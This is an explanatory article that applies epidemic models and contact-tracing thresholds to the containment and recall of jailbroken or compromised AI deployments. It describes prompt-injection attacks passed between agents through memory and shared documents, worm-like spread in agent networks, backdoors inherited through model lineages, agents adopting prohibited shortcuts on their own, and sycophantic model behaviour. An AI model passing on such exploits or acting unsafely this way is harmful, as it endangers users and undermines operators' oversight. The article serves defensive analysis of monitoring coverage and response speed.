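# Can tracing and isolation contain a spreading jailbreak? Epidemic thresholds and the recall of compromised AI deployments

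## What it means for a jailbreak to spread

A jailbreak is an input or technique that makes an AI model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse dangerous requests. Many also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block what looks harmful. After the Claude Fable 5 model was withdrawn from all users in June 2026 over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguished three grades of jailbreak by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests that were probably harmless anyway, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of such behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

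A popular model runs in many deployments, so a jailbreak that works in one may work in thousands. Containing it requires finding the affected deployments and dealing with each. Health authorities face a similar task in an outbreak. They use tracing, which starts from a known case to find others it may have infected or caught the infection from, and isolation, which keeps a case from infecting anyone else. Epidemiologists have formulas for when the two together end an outbreak. These formulas apply when cases cause further cases, which is only sometimes true of jailbreaks.

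### One model, many deployments

A deployment is one running use of a model. The simplest kind is the developer's own service, which runs the model on the developer's servers and gives users access through a website or a programming interface. Cloud companies resell access to the same model. Anthropic's models, for example, also run on Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Other firms build the model into their own products, such as a bank's help desk. Some deployments are agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that keeps state from one turn to the next, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and affects its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents.

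In all these cases the model can be hosted, meaning it runs on servers where its developer or a cloud provider can change it or switch it off. Other developers publish open weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model, which anyone can download. People run the copies on their own machines or train them further on new data, which produces a fine-tune. Cloud companies run open-weight models too, according to CTC at West Point, a US military research centre on terrorism, so some of these copies are on servers that somebody could shut down.

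Recall means withdrawing, disabling or repairing deployments after someone finds a flaw in them. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines it more narrowly, as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. It uses a separate term, withdrawal, for measures that aim to stop a system from reaching the market. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, whether or not it works.

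How well it works depends on the deployment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, which would be a withdrawal in the Act's sense, but existing copies would keep running, and people could keep sharing them.

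The other forms lie between these two. Resale adds steps. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it reopened its own services first and the three cloud platforms separately. A firm's integration has no copy of the model, so it changes as soon as the hosted model does. An agent is harder to recall because repairing the model does not erase what the agent has stored in its memory and files, and a thorough recall would have to clean those too. The developer can disable a fine-tune on its own servers as easily as any hosted model, but it cannot disable one that a stranger made from a downloaded copy, and it may not know that the copy exists.

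### Three processes that go by one name

In *technique sharing*, people pass a jailbreak to one another. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days as its example of a universal jailbreak. A user might read about such a prompt on a forum and use it to jailbreak a bank's chatbot and then a shop's, both built on the same model, without either chatbot passing anything to the other. Two proposed scales for rating jailbreaks measure how far this sharing has gone. CNAS rates "diffusion", or how many people can obtain or reproduce a technique. Anthropic rates "discoverability", giving full marks to a technique that is already public and zero to one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

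The CDC, the US public-health agency, separates common-source outbreaks, in which everyone is exposed to the same source, from propagated outbreaks, in which one person infects the next. One of its common-source examples is a run of *Salmonella* cases from contaminated salami in the winter of 2009–10. For AI deployments, a jailbreak technique that users share is a common source, like the salami. The technique may well be contagious among the people who trade it, and an epidemic model of those people could describe that. But switching off a bank's chatbot doesn't make a shop's chatbot any safer, because the user still knows the technique. If both chatbots run on the same AI model, repairing that model would protect both.

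A model made from another may inherit its weaknesses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. If the IBM model has a flaw, any of these derivatives may have had it since they were made, even if no attacker has ever tried them. The study compared models by licence, language and other catalogue data, and found siblings more alike than parent and child. It therefore supports using family trees to look for shared weaknesses, but doesn't show that models inherit them.

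Inheritance is not contagion, because a derivative receives the weakness once, when it is made, and cannot catch it later from a sibling. An investigator traces the weakness through the lineage, the record of which model was made from which. The distinction is less clear if someone plants a hidden harmful behaviour in a base model, since its derivatives may then inherit the compromise itself as well as the weakness, though finished models still do not infect each other. Casper and colleagues consider open-weight models more prone to this kind of inherited compromise because many people handle them.

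In *transmission between agents*, a compromised agent passes the exploit to another agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of personal assistants that never communicate directly, gives an example. Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report that, unknown to her, contains an attack, and the assistant stores the attack in its memory. When she later asks for a handoff document, the assistant writes the attack into it. Bob's assistant reads the document and now carries the attack too. This is contagion in the epidemic sense because one case caused another, and researchers have produced such chains in experiments. Alice's assistant, by contrast, was exposed to the seed, because it read the original report. If a hundred assistants had picked up the attack from that report and none had passed it on, there would have been no contagion despite the hundred cases.

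One incident can involve all three kinds of spread. Inheritance determines how many deployments are vulnerable, technique sharing produces attackers who cause the first cases, and transmission between agents multiplies those cases. Contact tracing directly addresses transmission between agents but does little about inheritance or technique sharing.

### The SEIR model and R0

Epidemiologists describe contagion with compartmental models, which sort a population into states and set the rates of movement between them. Boldrini, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *Models for digitally contact-traced epidemics*, use one with four states. Susceptible people (S) can catch the infection. Exposed people (E) have caught it but cannot yet infect others. Infectious people (I) can. Removed people (R) have recovered or are in isolation and infect nobody. With N for the size of the population, the textbook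 equations are:

```
dS/dt = −β·S·I/N
dE/dt =  β·S·I/N − ε·E
dI/dt =  ε·E − γ·I
dR/dt =  γ·I
```

The rate β is the number of new infections that one infectious person causes per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible. Exposed people become infectious at rate ε, so the latent period, the time between being infected and being able to infect others, lasts 1/ε days on average. Infectious people are removed at rate γ, so they stay infectious for 1/γ days on average.

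The basic reproduction number R0 is the average number of new cases that one case causes when nobody intervenes and nearly everyone is susceptible. If a case causes β infections a day for 1/γ days, then R0 = β/γ. For early COVID-19, Boldrini and colleagues take a latent period of three days, two infectious days without symptoms and an R0 of 2, so β is one infection per day. The latent period does not affect R0. It slows an epidemic without making it smaller, and it gives tracers time to reach contacts before they infect anyone.

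The threshold is 1 because at that value each case leads to one new case on average. With R0 = 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth generation has 1,024. With R0 = 0.5, each generation is half the size of the last. Below the threshold, outbreaks die out after an average of 1/(1 − R0) cases, including the first, which is two cases for R0 = 0.5, ten for 0.9 and a hundred for 0.99. Above 1, a large outbreak is possible but not certain, since the first case may be removed before it infects anyone. In the SEIR model with R0 = 2, a single introduction dies out half the time.

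R0 is easy to misuse. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) stress in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that it is not a biological constant, because it depends on behaviour and surroundings, and that estimates of it depend on the model used. *Why the Spectral Radius?*, an introduction to R0, explains that a highly infectious disease can also have a low R0 if people recover quickly. Isolation can therefore work without making anyone less susceptible, because it shortens the time in which a case can infect others.

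### Translating the terms

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, applies the four states to agents that adopt unsafe behaviour from one another. The table partly follows that scheme and extends it to deployments in general.

| Epidemic term | Counterpart for AI deployments | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Population (N) | All deployments that the exploit could reach | Doubtful: nobody has a full list of downloaded copies |
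| Contact | A message, file or tool output that one agent takes in from another | Close for agents; an unconnected copy has no contacts |
| Susceptible (S) | A deployment that has the weakness and is not compromised | Doubtful: a copy can be vulnerable without ever having been attacked, or being within reach of a case |
| Exposed (E) | An agent that has received the exploit and not yet acted on it | Doubtful: it may reject the exploit |
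| Infectious (I) | A compromised agent that passes the exploit on | Close |
| Removed (R) | A deployment that someone has isolated, reset or repaired | Doubtful: a reset agent may be reinfected |
| Infection rate (β) | New compromises per infectious agent per unit of time | Doubtful: it differs with connections and with the model |
| Latent period (1/ε) | Time from receiving the exploit to first passing it on | Doubtful: the user's workload sets it |
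| Removal rate (γ) | Speed at which operators or the agent itself end the compromise | Close |
| Symptoms | The first sign that a user or monitor notices | Doubtful: there may be none |
| First case | An agent that an attacker compromises directly | Doubtful: some agents go wrong unprompted |
| R0 | New compromises per compromised agent | Close for agents; undefined for technique sharing and inheritance |

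Reinfection changes the course of an outbreak most. In the SEIR model, removed people never become susceptible again, so an epidemic ends as fewer susceptible people remain. Wu and colleagues let a reset session become susceptible again, and *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026), which applies similar equations to AI models that train on machine-generated data, does the same for retrained models. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread through agent networks, drops the removed state. Without that state, the threshold is still R0 = 1, but above it the outbreak settles at a steady level, with a share 1 − 1/R0 of the agents compromised at any time. Cleaning alone then has to continue indefinitely, and the closest equivalent to immunity is a repair that closes the weakness.

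The same study shows how hard it is to assign a single R0 in this setting. It gives each agent five peers, and an attack on the most resistant model it tested succeeds 40% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 2, which the paper calls R0, but this counts only one cycle of interaction. If operators clean 5% of compromised agents per cycle, a case lasts about twenty cycles, and the paper's threshold formula gives roughly 21. That figure is closer to the definition of R0, which counts infections over the whole time a case is infectious. But it assumes that agents meet new peers every cycle, since an agent with five fixed peers cannot infect 21 others. If operators cleaned half of the compromised agents per cycle, the same formula would give about 1.6.

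Wu and colleagues also use "exposed" differently from the SEIR model, in which everyone exposed is already infected and will become infectious unless someone intervenes. Their exposed agent has only received the unsafe material, and it has a separate probability of adopting it. In the simplest case, their R0 is the number of agents to which a compromised agent passes material, multiplied by that probability. A tracer who treats every recipient as infected would therefore isolate many healthy agents. Their unit is a single session of an agent, which is smaller than a deployment, so one model can be compromised in one session and clean in another at the same time.

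The SEIR equations have no direct route from susceptible to infectious. Wu and colleagues add one for agents that turn to a prohibited shortcut on their own. This may be rare in any one decision, but agents make many decisions. If each of 100,000 independent decisions has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a case this way, the probability of at least one case is about 63% under their formula. An R0 below 1 would keep the resulting clusters small, but it would not prevent new ones from starting.

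Finally, the equations assume that everyone mixes evenly and that the rates stay constant. But agents meet through particular files, channels and users, and what they pass on can change along the way. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) tests the assumption of constant rates on the spread of alarm through a simulated evacuation. Its agents moved freely, which should have suited the equations, but neither of two standard models, one with lasting immunity and one with reinfection, could reproduce both phases of the spread with a single pair of rates.

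## A closed-form threshold for tracing with limited coverage and delay

The SEIR equations describe an epidemic without tracing. The effect of tracing depends on how many cases the tracers can see and how quickly their warnings arrive. Most models that include both factors have to be solved by computer, one scenario at a time, but the model of Boldrini and colleagues is simple enough to give a formula for the threshold.

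The threshold was derived for the contact-tracing phone apps of the COVID-19 pandemic. Such an app records which other users have been close by. When a user falls ill and tests positive, the app notifies those contacts, who then isolate. The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be a shared log of the messages they send, with the sender and recipient of each. When an operator finds a compromised agent, the log shows which agents received its messages, and their operators can disconnect them.

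### Tracked and untracked cases

Coverage, written α, is the share of the population that the tracing system can see. For an app it is the share of people who have it installed and running, and for AI it is the share of deployments whose connections somebody records. The model splits exposed and infectious people into tracked (T) and untracked (U). While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the equations are:

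```
dE_U/dt = (1−α)·β·(I_U + I_T) − ε·E_U
dI_U/dt = ε·E_U − γ·I_U
dE_T/dt = α·β·(I_U + I_T) − θ·I_T − ε·E_T
dI_T/dt = ε·E_T − (γ + ψ)·I_T
```

Each infectious person causes new cases at rate β, and a share α of those cases is tracked. Notices remove exposed contacts at rate θ and infectious contacts at rate ψ. Both rates are per tracked infectious case, because the app sends notices only when a tracked person tests positive. Only tracked contacts receive them.

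The rate γ has a narrower meaning here than in the plain SEIR model. It is the rate at which infectious people develop symptoms, because this model assumes that anyone with symptoms isolates. R0 = β/γ therefore counts only infections that happen before symptoms begin, and the formula shows whether tracing can contain those.

According to the paper's main theorem, tracing controls the epidemic when

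```
α > (1 + γ/(θ+ψ)) · (1 − γ/β)
```

The proof rests on the sign of one number. Solutions to equations like these are sums of exponentials, and their growth rates are the roots of a polynomial, here of degree four. A positive root means a growing epidemic. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as there are sign changes in its list of coefficients. The first two coefficients are always positive. Boldrini and colleagues find that whenever the last one, k₀, is positive, the two in the middle are positive too, so there is no sign change and no positive root. When k₀ is negative there is exactly one of each. Up to a positive factor,

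```
k₀ = α·β·(θ+ψ) − (β−γ)·(γ+θ+ψ)
```

Requiring k₀ > 0 and dividing by β(θ+ψ) gives the theorem. The published proof has a weak step, since it uses Descartes' rule to conclude that all four roots are real, but the rule only gives a maximum number of real roots. The result still holds because tracing cannot remove more exposed contacts than a tracked case infects, so θ never exceeds αβ and no group of cases reduces the inflow into another. The fastest-growing solution of such a system always has a real growth rate.

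The condition is easier to read in another arrangement:

```
(1−α)·R0 + α·β/(γ+θ+ψ) < 1
```

The left side is a weighted average of the number of new cases each case causes. Untracked cases, a share 1 − α of the total, cause R0 new cases each. Tracked cases count as if they stayed infectious for 1/(γ+θ+ψ) days instead of 1/γ. The latent period does not appear, because it matters only through its effect on θ and ψ.

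### When the notice arrives

Suppose an app user who has no symptoms yet infects another user. The infector develops symptoms after a time C′ and gets a test result after a further time D, so the notice reaches the contact C′ + D after the infection. Boldrini and colleagues call D the testing delay. It corresponds to the turnaround of a recall, the time from the first sign of a compromise to the notice to its contacts.

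Meanwhile the contact passes through a latent period L and then an infectious period C. If C′ + D is shorter than L, the contact is notified before becoming infectious, and isolation prevents every infection they would have caused. If C′ + D is between L and L + C, the contact has probably infected some people already, and isolation prevents the rest. If it is longer than L + C, the notice has no effect, because the contact already has symptoms and is isolating.

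Write p_E and p_I for the probabilities that the notice arrives in the exposed and infectious periods. A tracked case infects other tracked people at rate αβ, so θ = p_E·αβ and ψ = p_I·αβ. The sum of the two probabilities is the timely share s, the share of notices that arrive before the contact has finished infecting others:

```
s = P(C′ + D < L + C)        θ + ψ = s·α·β
```

Only the sum matters because the equations use constant rates. Under a constant rate of leaving the infectious state, someone who has been infectious for a day has as much infectious time ahead, on average, as someone who has just started. An early notice and a late one therefore each prevent R0 further infections on average, though the late one cannot undo those that have already happened. Where infectious periods have a fairly fixed length, late notices prevent fewer infections than the formula implies.

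With the paper's COVID-19 averages of three days for L and two for C, and a standard deviation of half a day for each, the infector's remaining symptom-free time averages about one day. About 97% of notices are timely when the testing delay is fixed at two days. The share falls to 83% at three days, 49% at four and 14% at five. It falls slowly at first and then quickly because the contacts' infectious periods all end at about the same time.

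Only the ratios between these durations matter. If an exploit's latent and infectious periods last minutes rather than a virus's days, the turnaround must also be minutes to achieve the same timely share.

### How much coverage control requires

Boldrini and colleagues leave θ and ψ in their condition, although both depend on α. The substitution is not in their paper, but it takes one line. Replacing θ + ψ with sαβ and β/γ with R0 gives

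```
s·R0·α² − s·(R0−1)·α − (R0−1)/R0 > 0
```

and solving the quadratic gives the coverage needed:

```
α > (R0−1)/(2·R0) · [1 + √(1 + 4/(s·(R0−1)))]
```

| R0 | Ideal limit, 1 − 1/R0 | Coverage needed, s = 1 | s = 0.75 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 47% | 52% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 67% | 74% | 85% |
| 2 | 50% | 81% | 88% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 91% | 97% | impossible |
| 4 | 75% | 95% | 100% | impossible |

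If every notice is timely, tracing needs to cover 81% of the population at R0 = 2, 91% at R0 = 3 and 95% at R0 = 4. If only half of the notices are timely, even 100% coverage at R0 = 2 just keeps the epidemic from growing or shrinking. Setting α = 1 in the quadratic shows that full coverage works only if s > 1 − 1/R0, so when too few notices are timely, tracing fails at any level of coverage.

The second column gives the paper's ideal limit, in which θ + ψ grows without bound to represent instantaneous tracing. The required coverage then falls to 1 − 1/R0, which is also the herd immunity threshold, the share of a population that must be immune for an epidemic to decline. This limit cannot be reached, because θ + ψ equals sαβ and s is at most 1, so θ + ψ never exceeds αβ. Even with the fastest possible notices, the coverage needed at R0 = 2 is 81%, compared with 50% in the ideal limit.

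The gap exists because a vaccinated person is protected against everyone, while a tracked person is warned only if their infector is tracked too. If people mix evenly, both are tracked in α² of all transmissions, so at 50% coverage tracing can act on a quarter of them. The gap is proportionally largest for slow epidemics. At R0 = 1.1, the ideal limit is 9%, but the formula requires 34%, nearly four times as much.

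Counting cases generation by generation gives the same inequality without the differential equations. A tracked case with a tracked infector receives a timely notice with probability s, and the notice prevents R0 infections on average, so such a case causes R0(1 − s) infections on average. Every other case causes R0. At full coverage, every case after the first is a tracked case with a tracked infector, so the outbreak shrinks if R0(1 − s) < 1, which is again the condition s > 1 − 1/R0. With partial coverage, the same count gives the quadratic. It also makes explicit the assumption that people who isolate after a notice still set off notices of their own, but only at the time when their symptoms would have begun.

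The model also assumes that every tracked case eventually raises an alarm, but some compromised agents may never show a sign that anyone notices. If only a share q of cases raises an alarm, qs replaces s throughout, so missing half of the cases has the same effect as sending half of the notices too late.

A response that meets the condition may still not achieve what its organisers want. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, distinguish several meanings of "under control", including local elimination, preventing epidemic growth, and keeping severe cases within hospital capacity. The formula addresses only epidemic growth. An outbreak just below the threshold can still produce a hundred cases from a single introduction, which may be too many if each case is an agent with access to a company's accounts.

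### An exploit with no latent period

A latent period gives tracers time to isolate a compromised deployment before it spreads the attack. An agent that forwards an exploit in its next message has almost no latent period, while an assistant that carries the attack in memory until its user happens to ask for a document has a longer one. The formula shows how much this extra time helps tracing.

Set L to zero and let every active period, the time in which a compromised agent passes the exploit on, end at the constant rate γ. The alarm comes when the infector's active period ends, and the notice follows at rate μ, so the average turnaround is 1/μ. For the notice to be timely, two things must happen in order. The infector has to stop before the contact does, and since both stop at the same rate, the probability is one half. After that, the notice must arrive before the contact stops, which has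 probability μ/(μ+γ). Hence

```
s = ½ · μ/(μ+γ)
```

s stays below one half however fast the notices are. Since control needs s > 1 − 1/R0, this kind of tracing cannot control an exploit with an R0 of 2 or more, even if it covers every deployment. If the average turnaround is as long as the average active period, s is a quarter and the limit on R0 is 1.33. If the turnaround is a tenth as long as the active period, the limit is 1.83.

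If the model includes an exponentially distributed latent period and notices are instant, full coverage can control an R0 of up to 2 × (1 + average latent period / average active period). A latent period as long as the active one doubles this limit from 2 to 4. In the COVID-19 example, the limit is 5.

Even the limit of 2 is optimistic. *Stochastic epidemic models featuring contact tracing with delays* (Ball, Knock and O'Neill, 2015) gives tracers separate probabilities of interviewing untraced and traced cases. If they interview every untraced case and no traced one, traced cases never name anyone. Solving that model with no latent period, instant notices and complete naming gives a limit of about 1.67. If all active periods have the same fixed length, the limit is √2, or about 1.41. In both versions, the infections that a traced case caused before its isolation start new chains that nobody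 is following.

These limits depend on tracing one step at a time. If tracers interview every traced case immediately, and every case names all its contacts, detecting the first case cuts off everything that descends from it, whatever R0 is. But Ball and colleagues prove, for exponential infectious periods, that if notices can take longer than the latent period, there is a contact rate above which the chain of named cases can itself grow without end. In one of their examples, with no latent period and an average delay 1.4 times the infectious period, this happens at an R0 of about 1.99, even though every interviewed case names all its contacts.

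Tracing can be faster in software than among people, because a log can supply a whole chain of contacts as quickly as a single link, while a health worker has to conduct an interview at each link. This is only possible if the log covers both ends of each connection.

If an agent's active period ends because an operator detects the compromise, faster detection raises γ and so lowers R0, which faster notices do not. It does not lift s above one half, because it shortens the contact's active period as much as the infector's. Halving the average time to detection lowers an exploit's R0 from 3 to 1.5. Tracing can then contain the exploit only if μ is more than twice the new γ, and even then only with nearly complete coverage.

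### The COVID-19 results

Boldrini and colleagues conclude that apps alone could rarely have contained COVID-19. Doing so would have required a testing turnaround of about one day and uptake above 80%. They also vary each condition separately. Lengthening the latent period from one day to three or five leaves more time for testing. Lengthening the infectious period from two days to five or eight at the same R0 also helps, since more contacts are still infectious when they are notified. Raising R0 hinders control the most. At R0 = 4 the required uptake is around 95%, which they consider unrealistic because of old phones and public distrust. They therefore recommend combining apps with masks and distancing, which lower β.

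Actual uptake was far lower in some places. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* (Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from Norway's first app, which covered 12.5% of adults. If users and non-users had mixed evenly, both people would have had the app in about 1.6% of contacts. The technology worked well, with a measured tracing efficacy of 80%, so low coverage was the larger problem.

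The paper's claim that tracing has "zero impact" when turnaround exceeds four days is too strong. At four days, just under half of the notices are still timely, and stopping an epidemic with R0 = 2 requires more than half. Even full coverage would not stop that epidemic, but tracing would still slow it. At R0 = 1.5, tracing with the same turnaround would stop the epidemic if coverage reached about 86%.

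In other respects the paper is too optimistic. Its equations imply exponential infectious periods, which vary widely from person to person, but its calculation of s uses periods that nearly all last about two days. If all the durations are exponential with the same averages, only 80% of notices are timely even with instant test results, and the coverage needed at R0 = 2 rises from 81% to 86%. An exponential testing delay averaging one day lowers s to 68% and raises the required coverage to 90%. Variation lowers s because some contacts finish infecting others long before their infector shows symptoms.

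The value of R0, by contrast, raises the required coverage. Boldrini and colleagues take R0 = 2 from an early estimate in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020) and treat all of it as transmission before symptoms. In that estimate, 0.8 of the 2.0 infections came from people who already had symptoms. If everyone with symptoms isolated, as the model assumes, about 1.2 would remain, and the formula would require coverage of just under half the population instead of 81%. That is a lower bound, because some of the remaining infections come from contaminated surroundings, which no app can trace, and some come from people who never develop symptoms and so never trigger tracing. Still, the well-known figure of 80% depends heavily on whether R0 includes infections from people who already have symptoms.

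For AI deployments, the corresponding mistake would be to measure R0 in a laboratory where nobody intervenes, then use it in a formula that already assumes known cases are isolated. This would overstate the coverage needed wherever operators do shut down agents that visibly misbehave.

### Even mixing, large numbers and unlimited tracers

The formula treats every contact as equally likely. Boldrini and colleagues say that it suits an epidemic in which many people are already infecting others, not the first few cases. At the start, chance and how many contacts each early case has largely decide whether an epidemic takes off. A recall team dealing with five compromised agents is in that early phase.

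The assumption of even mixing also means that tracked and untracked people meet at random. But the agents inside one company's logging system may deal mostly with each other. Tracing would then detect a larger share of transmissions than α², but the exploit could circulate undisturbed among whole groups of unlogged agents. Models that represent the network explicitly, or leave part of it hidden, can include this clustering.

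The model treats false alarms as harmless. Some people who receive a notice are not infected, and they return to the susceptible group after a negative test. That group is so large that their temporary absence does not affect the spread. In an AI deployment, however, a false alarm could disconnect a service such as a bank's help desk. The model also keeps s constant as cases accumulate, although tracing teams have limited capacity. Thompson and colleagues warn that tracing may contain a small outbreak but become unworkable once there are more cases than testers and tracers can handle. In the formula, s would then fall, so an outbreak that tracing could have stopped in its first week may be impossible to stop that way by its third, even if R0 has not changed.

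### Models that need a computer

The idea of judging controllability by timing goes back to *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004). In their model, infectiousness can rise and fall over the course of an infection, whereas the SEIR model keeps it constant. The key quantity is the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them. If people isolate perfectly as soon as symptoms appear, isolation alone controls the outbreak when R0 multiplied by that share is below 1.

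Fraser and colleagues estimated that less than 11% of SARS transmission in 2003 occurred before symptoms and that R0 was 2 to 4 in Hong Kong, so isolation was enough. For smallpox, less than 20% of transmission occurs before symptoms, but R0 is 4 to 10, so tracing is needed as well. They considered influenza very hard to control, with 30% to 50% of transmission before symptoms, and HIV harder still, with over 80%. An exploit that gives no outward sign while it spreads would belong with HIV, however low its R0.

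With tracing included in their model, the threshold reduces to an algebraic equation if the time to symptoms follows an exponential curve, and to an explicit formula if infectiousness does too. For realistic curves they ran simulations. The results matched their equations when isolation was perfect, but when it was imperfect the equations overestimated the effect of tracing, sometimes substantially. This is because the equations treated isolating a case and tracing its contacts as independent events. In reality, a person who escapes isolation usually isn't interviewed either, so their contacts are missed too. Likewise, if an operator overlooked a compromised agent, the agent's contacts would also go untraced.

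Ferretti and colleagues solved the same equations numerically for COVID-19. From 40 pairs of people in which one had infected the other, they estimated an average of five days between the two infections, and found that tracing by interview was too slow. An app that notified contacts instantly could bring the epidemic below the threshold, but in Europe, where the epidemic was growing faster, nearly everyone would have had to use the app and comply. They calculated the efficacy of tracing as the square of the app's uptake, which is the same α² as in the closed-form condition, multiplied by the chance that the app detects an infectious contact and by the reduction in infectiousness after a notice. They did not model traced people setting off further tracing, which they expected would make apps more effective.

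Zhang and Britton (2024), in *An SEIR network epidemic model with manual and digital contact tracing*, combine apps with interviews, again with tracing limited to one step. With realistic values, the two methods together reduce R0 by 20% to 30%, so other measures would first have to lower it to between 1.2 and 1.4 for tracing to bring it below 1. They also find that the combined effect is smaller than the two separate effects would suggest, because both methods succeed with contacts infected shortly before the infector's diagnosis and fail with those infected early on. A second tracing system therefore adds less than its own success rate implies, unless it is faster or finds contacts that the first misses.

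Published thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different things. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions*, a systematic review of COVID-19 studies, lists one model that gets R below 1 with 90% of contacts traced within half a day and 90% effective quarantine. Another gets R below 1 with 80% traced after 3.5 days. The tracing percentages are shares of contacts rather than people. If a system detects a contact only when both parties take part, 89% of the population must join to trace 80% of contacts, and 95% must join to trace 90%.

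## Tracing speed and missed alarms in network models

The closed-form threshold assumes that every tracked case eventually raises an alarm, and that tracing reaches a contact's own contacts only after that contact raises an alarm. *To trace or not to trace* (de Meijere, Pugliese and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. It also models the network of contacts, because without one its tracing would not affect the threshold.

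### Why tracing drops out when everyone mixes evenly

The model has four states. Three are the susceptible (S), infectious (I) and removed (R) states of the SEIR equations. Some infected nodes raise an alarm and enter the fourth, a tracing state (T), in which they no longer infect anyone but alert their infected contacts. With even mixing, and with S and T as shares of the population, the equation for infected nodes is:

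```
dI/dt = τ·S·I − (g + h)·I − c·T·I
```

Infection happens at rate τ. Infected nodes either raise an alarm, at rate g, or stop being infectious without being noticed, at rate h. Tracing removes infected nodes at rate c when they meet a node in the tracing state.

The last term contains the product of two small numbers. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 agents are compromised and another 5 have raised alarms. If those 5 contact other agents at random, about one contact in 10,000 reaches a compromised agent. An outbreak half that size would have half as many new infections but only a quarter as many successful traces. Near the start, therefore, tracing removes almost no agents, and the outbreak grows if τ > g + h, whatever c is.

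Boldrini and colleagues' condition also assumes even mixing, but it avoids this problem because its notices go to the people the case infected. Doubling the number of tracked cases then doubles the number of removals, however rare the infection is. De Meijere and colleagues point out that other models in which tracing follows the infection share this property. A threshold for tracing therefore requires some record of who infected whom. A network provides one indirectly, since the neighbours of a known case are much more likely to be infected than strangers are.

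### The critical tracing rate

In the network version, each node has n neighbours on average, and infection and tracing both travel along the links. The equations count single nodes and linked pairs, such as an infected node linked to a susceptible one. The number of such pairs depends on the number of chains of three nodes, which the model estimates from the pairs by assuming that once a node's state is known, its neighbours' states are independent of one another.

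All rates are in units of g + h, the rate at which infected nodes stop being infectious without tracing, so one unit of time is the average infectious period without tracing. The alarm share is q = g/(g + h). Tracing activity at a node ends at rate a, and the basic reproduction number is R0 = τ(n − 2). This R0 can differ from the average number of new cases per case, but both equal 1 at the epidemic threshold. With n = 10 and R0 = 2, for example, an infected node passes the infection along each link with probability 0.2, which gives an average of 1.8 new cases over the nine links that do not lead back to its infector.

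The usual way to find a threshold is to examine the equations at the point where nobody is infected, but here that would mean dividing by zero. De Meijere and colleagues instead use three ratios: the average numbers of susceptible, infected and tracing neighbours that an infected node has, written x, y and z. These settle within a short time, well before the outbreak has grown much. Setting the growth of the outbreak to zero at the settled values gives

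```
τ·x = 1 + c·z
c·z = (R0 − 1)·n/(n − 1)
y   = τ·x/R0
```

and a fourth equation, for links between infected and tracing nodes, then fixes the critical tracing rate:

```
c* = (a + R0)·(R0 − 1)/F
F  = [R0·(n·q − 1) + (1 − q)]/(n·R0)
```

The product c·z is the rate at which tracing removes an infected node. For n = 10 and R0 = 2 it has to be 1.11, so tracing must remove infected nodes slightly faster than they would stop being infectious without it. If every case raises an alarm and a = 1, an infected node at the threshold has on average 8.4 susceptible neighbours, 1.1 infected ones and 0.33 in the tracing state. With even mixing, the number of neighbours in the tracing state would be close to zero at the start of an outbreak.

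F falls as alarms become rarer. It reaches zero at

```
q_min = (R0 − 1)/(n·R0 − 1)
```

and below this alarm share no tracing rate is high enough. The table gives critical rates for n = 10 and a = 1. Its second column uses an older formula that assumes very fast tracing and an alarm from every case.

| R0 | Older formula, q = 1 | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | Minimum q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 21 | 3.6% |
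| 2 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 67 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 19 | 267 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 3.3 | 17 | 36 | 667 | 7.7% |

Suppose a compromised agent spreads an exploit for an hour on average if nobody traces it, and that R0 is 2. If every case raises an alarm, each notice can take 18 minutes on average to reach a compromised neighbour and isolate it. If half of the cases do, it can take eight and a half minutes, and if one in ten does, 54 seconds. Software could meet even the 54-second limit, but a person who has to approve each isolation probably could not.

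The minimum alarm share exists because tracing moves from one compromised node to the next and cannot pass through a node that stopped being infectious without an alarm. If a user closes an agent's session without noticing that it was compromised, tracing can't pass between the agents it infected and the rest of the outbreak. The model is too pessimistic here when a message log survives, because tracers could follow the log through the closed session.

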